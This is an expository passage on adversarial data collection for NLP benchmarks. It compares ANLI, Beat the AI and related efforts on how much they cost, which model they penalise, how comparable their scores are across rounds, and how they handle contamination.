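Experiments on training data offer some indirect evidence about coverage. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions either against a model or without one. Models trained on the questions written against a model usually did better on other adversarial sets but worse on a varied collection of outside tests, as one would expect if failures are an unrepresentative sample of the task. Wallace and colleagues' results after 20 rounds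 are more favourable to adversarial collection, at least for the same passages, and their workers' statements had a wider vocabulary when a model was involved. The number of rounds may explain the difference, because statements written without a model were also better training data in the early rounds of that experiment.

Bowman and Dahl see a use for adversarial competitions, in which people attack several systems and the organisers compare how hard each one is to fool. *Beat the AI* used a similar setup. Workers fooled BiDAF on 59 percent of attempts, BERT on 47 percent and RoBERTa on 44 percent, which matches the models' ranking on SQuAD. Being the filter model put no model at a disadvantage, because each faced questions aimed at it.

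### What re-collection costs and whom it penalises

A fixed test set usually penalises an old model that few people still want to rank, such as ResNet-50. Collecting new items against each new model penalises the newest one instead, whose rank people most want to know, as happened to CLIP on ImageNet-Hard. RoBERTa's position on rounds 2 and 3 of ANLI is therefore a poor guide to how it compares with XLNet. ANLI's training data includes statements that its filter models classified correctly, so researchers could use it to check how much a later model gains from making different errors from the filter models. But nobody has verified all of those labels, and researchers would have to leave out any model that trained on the data.

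Scores from different rounds are also hard to compare, though Kiela and colleagues reply that translation researchers have long accepted a new test every year. Running old models on each new round would make comparison easier, and Dynaboard made that possible for uploaded models, but companies withdraw many commercial ones. The rounds can also differ in content. Of the statements the ANLI team analysed, 38 percent from round 1 involved numbers or dates, compared with far fewer from round 3, so a lower score on round 3 partly reflects different subject matter.

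Re-collection is also expensive. According to Kiela and colleagues, a checked item cost about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MNLI and $1.00 for ANLI. AdversarialQA cost about $27,000 in total, or $0.75 a question. Wallace and colleagues put the cost at roughly twice that of ordinary collection. The cost also tends to rise as models improve. In ANLI's first round, 18 percent of attempts produced a checked failure, compared with 8 or 9 percent in the next two. The average time per checked failure rose from 3.3 minutes in round 1 to 5.9 in round 2, then fell to 4.7 in round 3. A fixed set costs nothing more once it exists, so re-collection is worth the money only if the new set stays informative for longer or shows more about models.

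### New questions are not always harder questions

Many recent tests replace their questions for a different reason, so that models won't have seen the answers in training. The builders add new questions of the same kind, whether or not any model fails the new ones. Haimes and colleagues, for example, wrote new questions to match TruthfulQA's. Replacing questions this way removes points that models earned from memory but creates no filter penalty, and scores stay roughly comparable if the new questions match the old ones.

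Collecting new items doesn't make a test hard. *BeyondBench* (2025) is a reasoning test designed to resist contamination, and GPT-5 scored 97 percent on its easy problems and 72 percent on its hard ones. Once models master the kind of question a test asks, replacing its questions with similar ones won't lower their scores for long.

Few tests from 2025 and 2026 seem to collect new questions that each successive model fails. Humanity's Last Exam, the best-known recent test built from models' failures, collected its questions once, and later models have been tested on the same ones. A further round would need questions too hard for models that already answer many of the original ones correctly.
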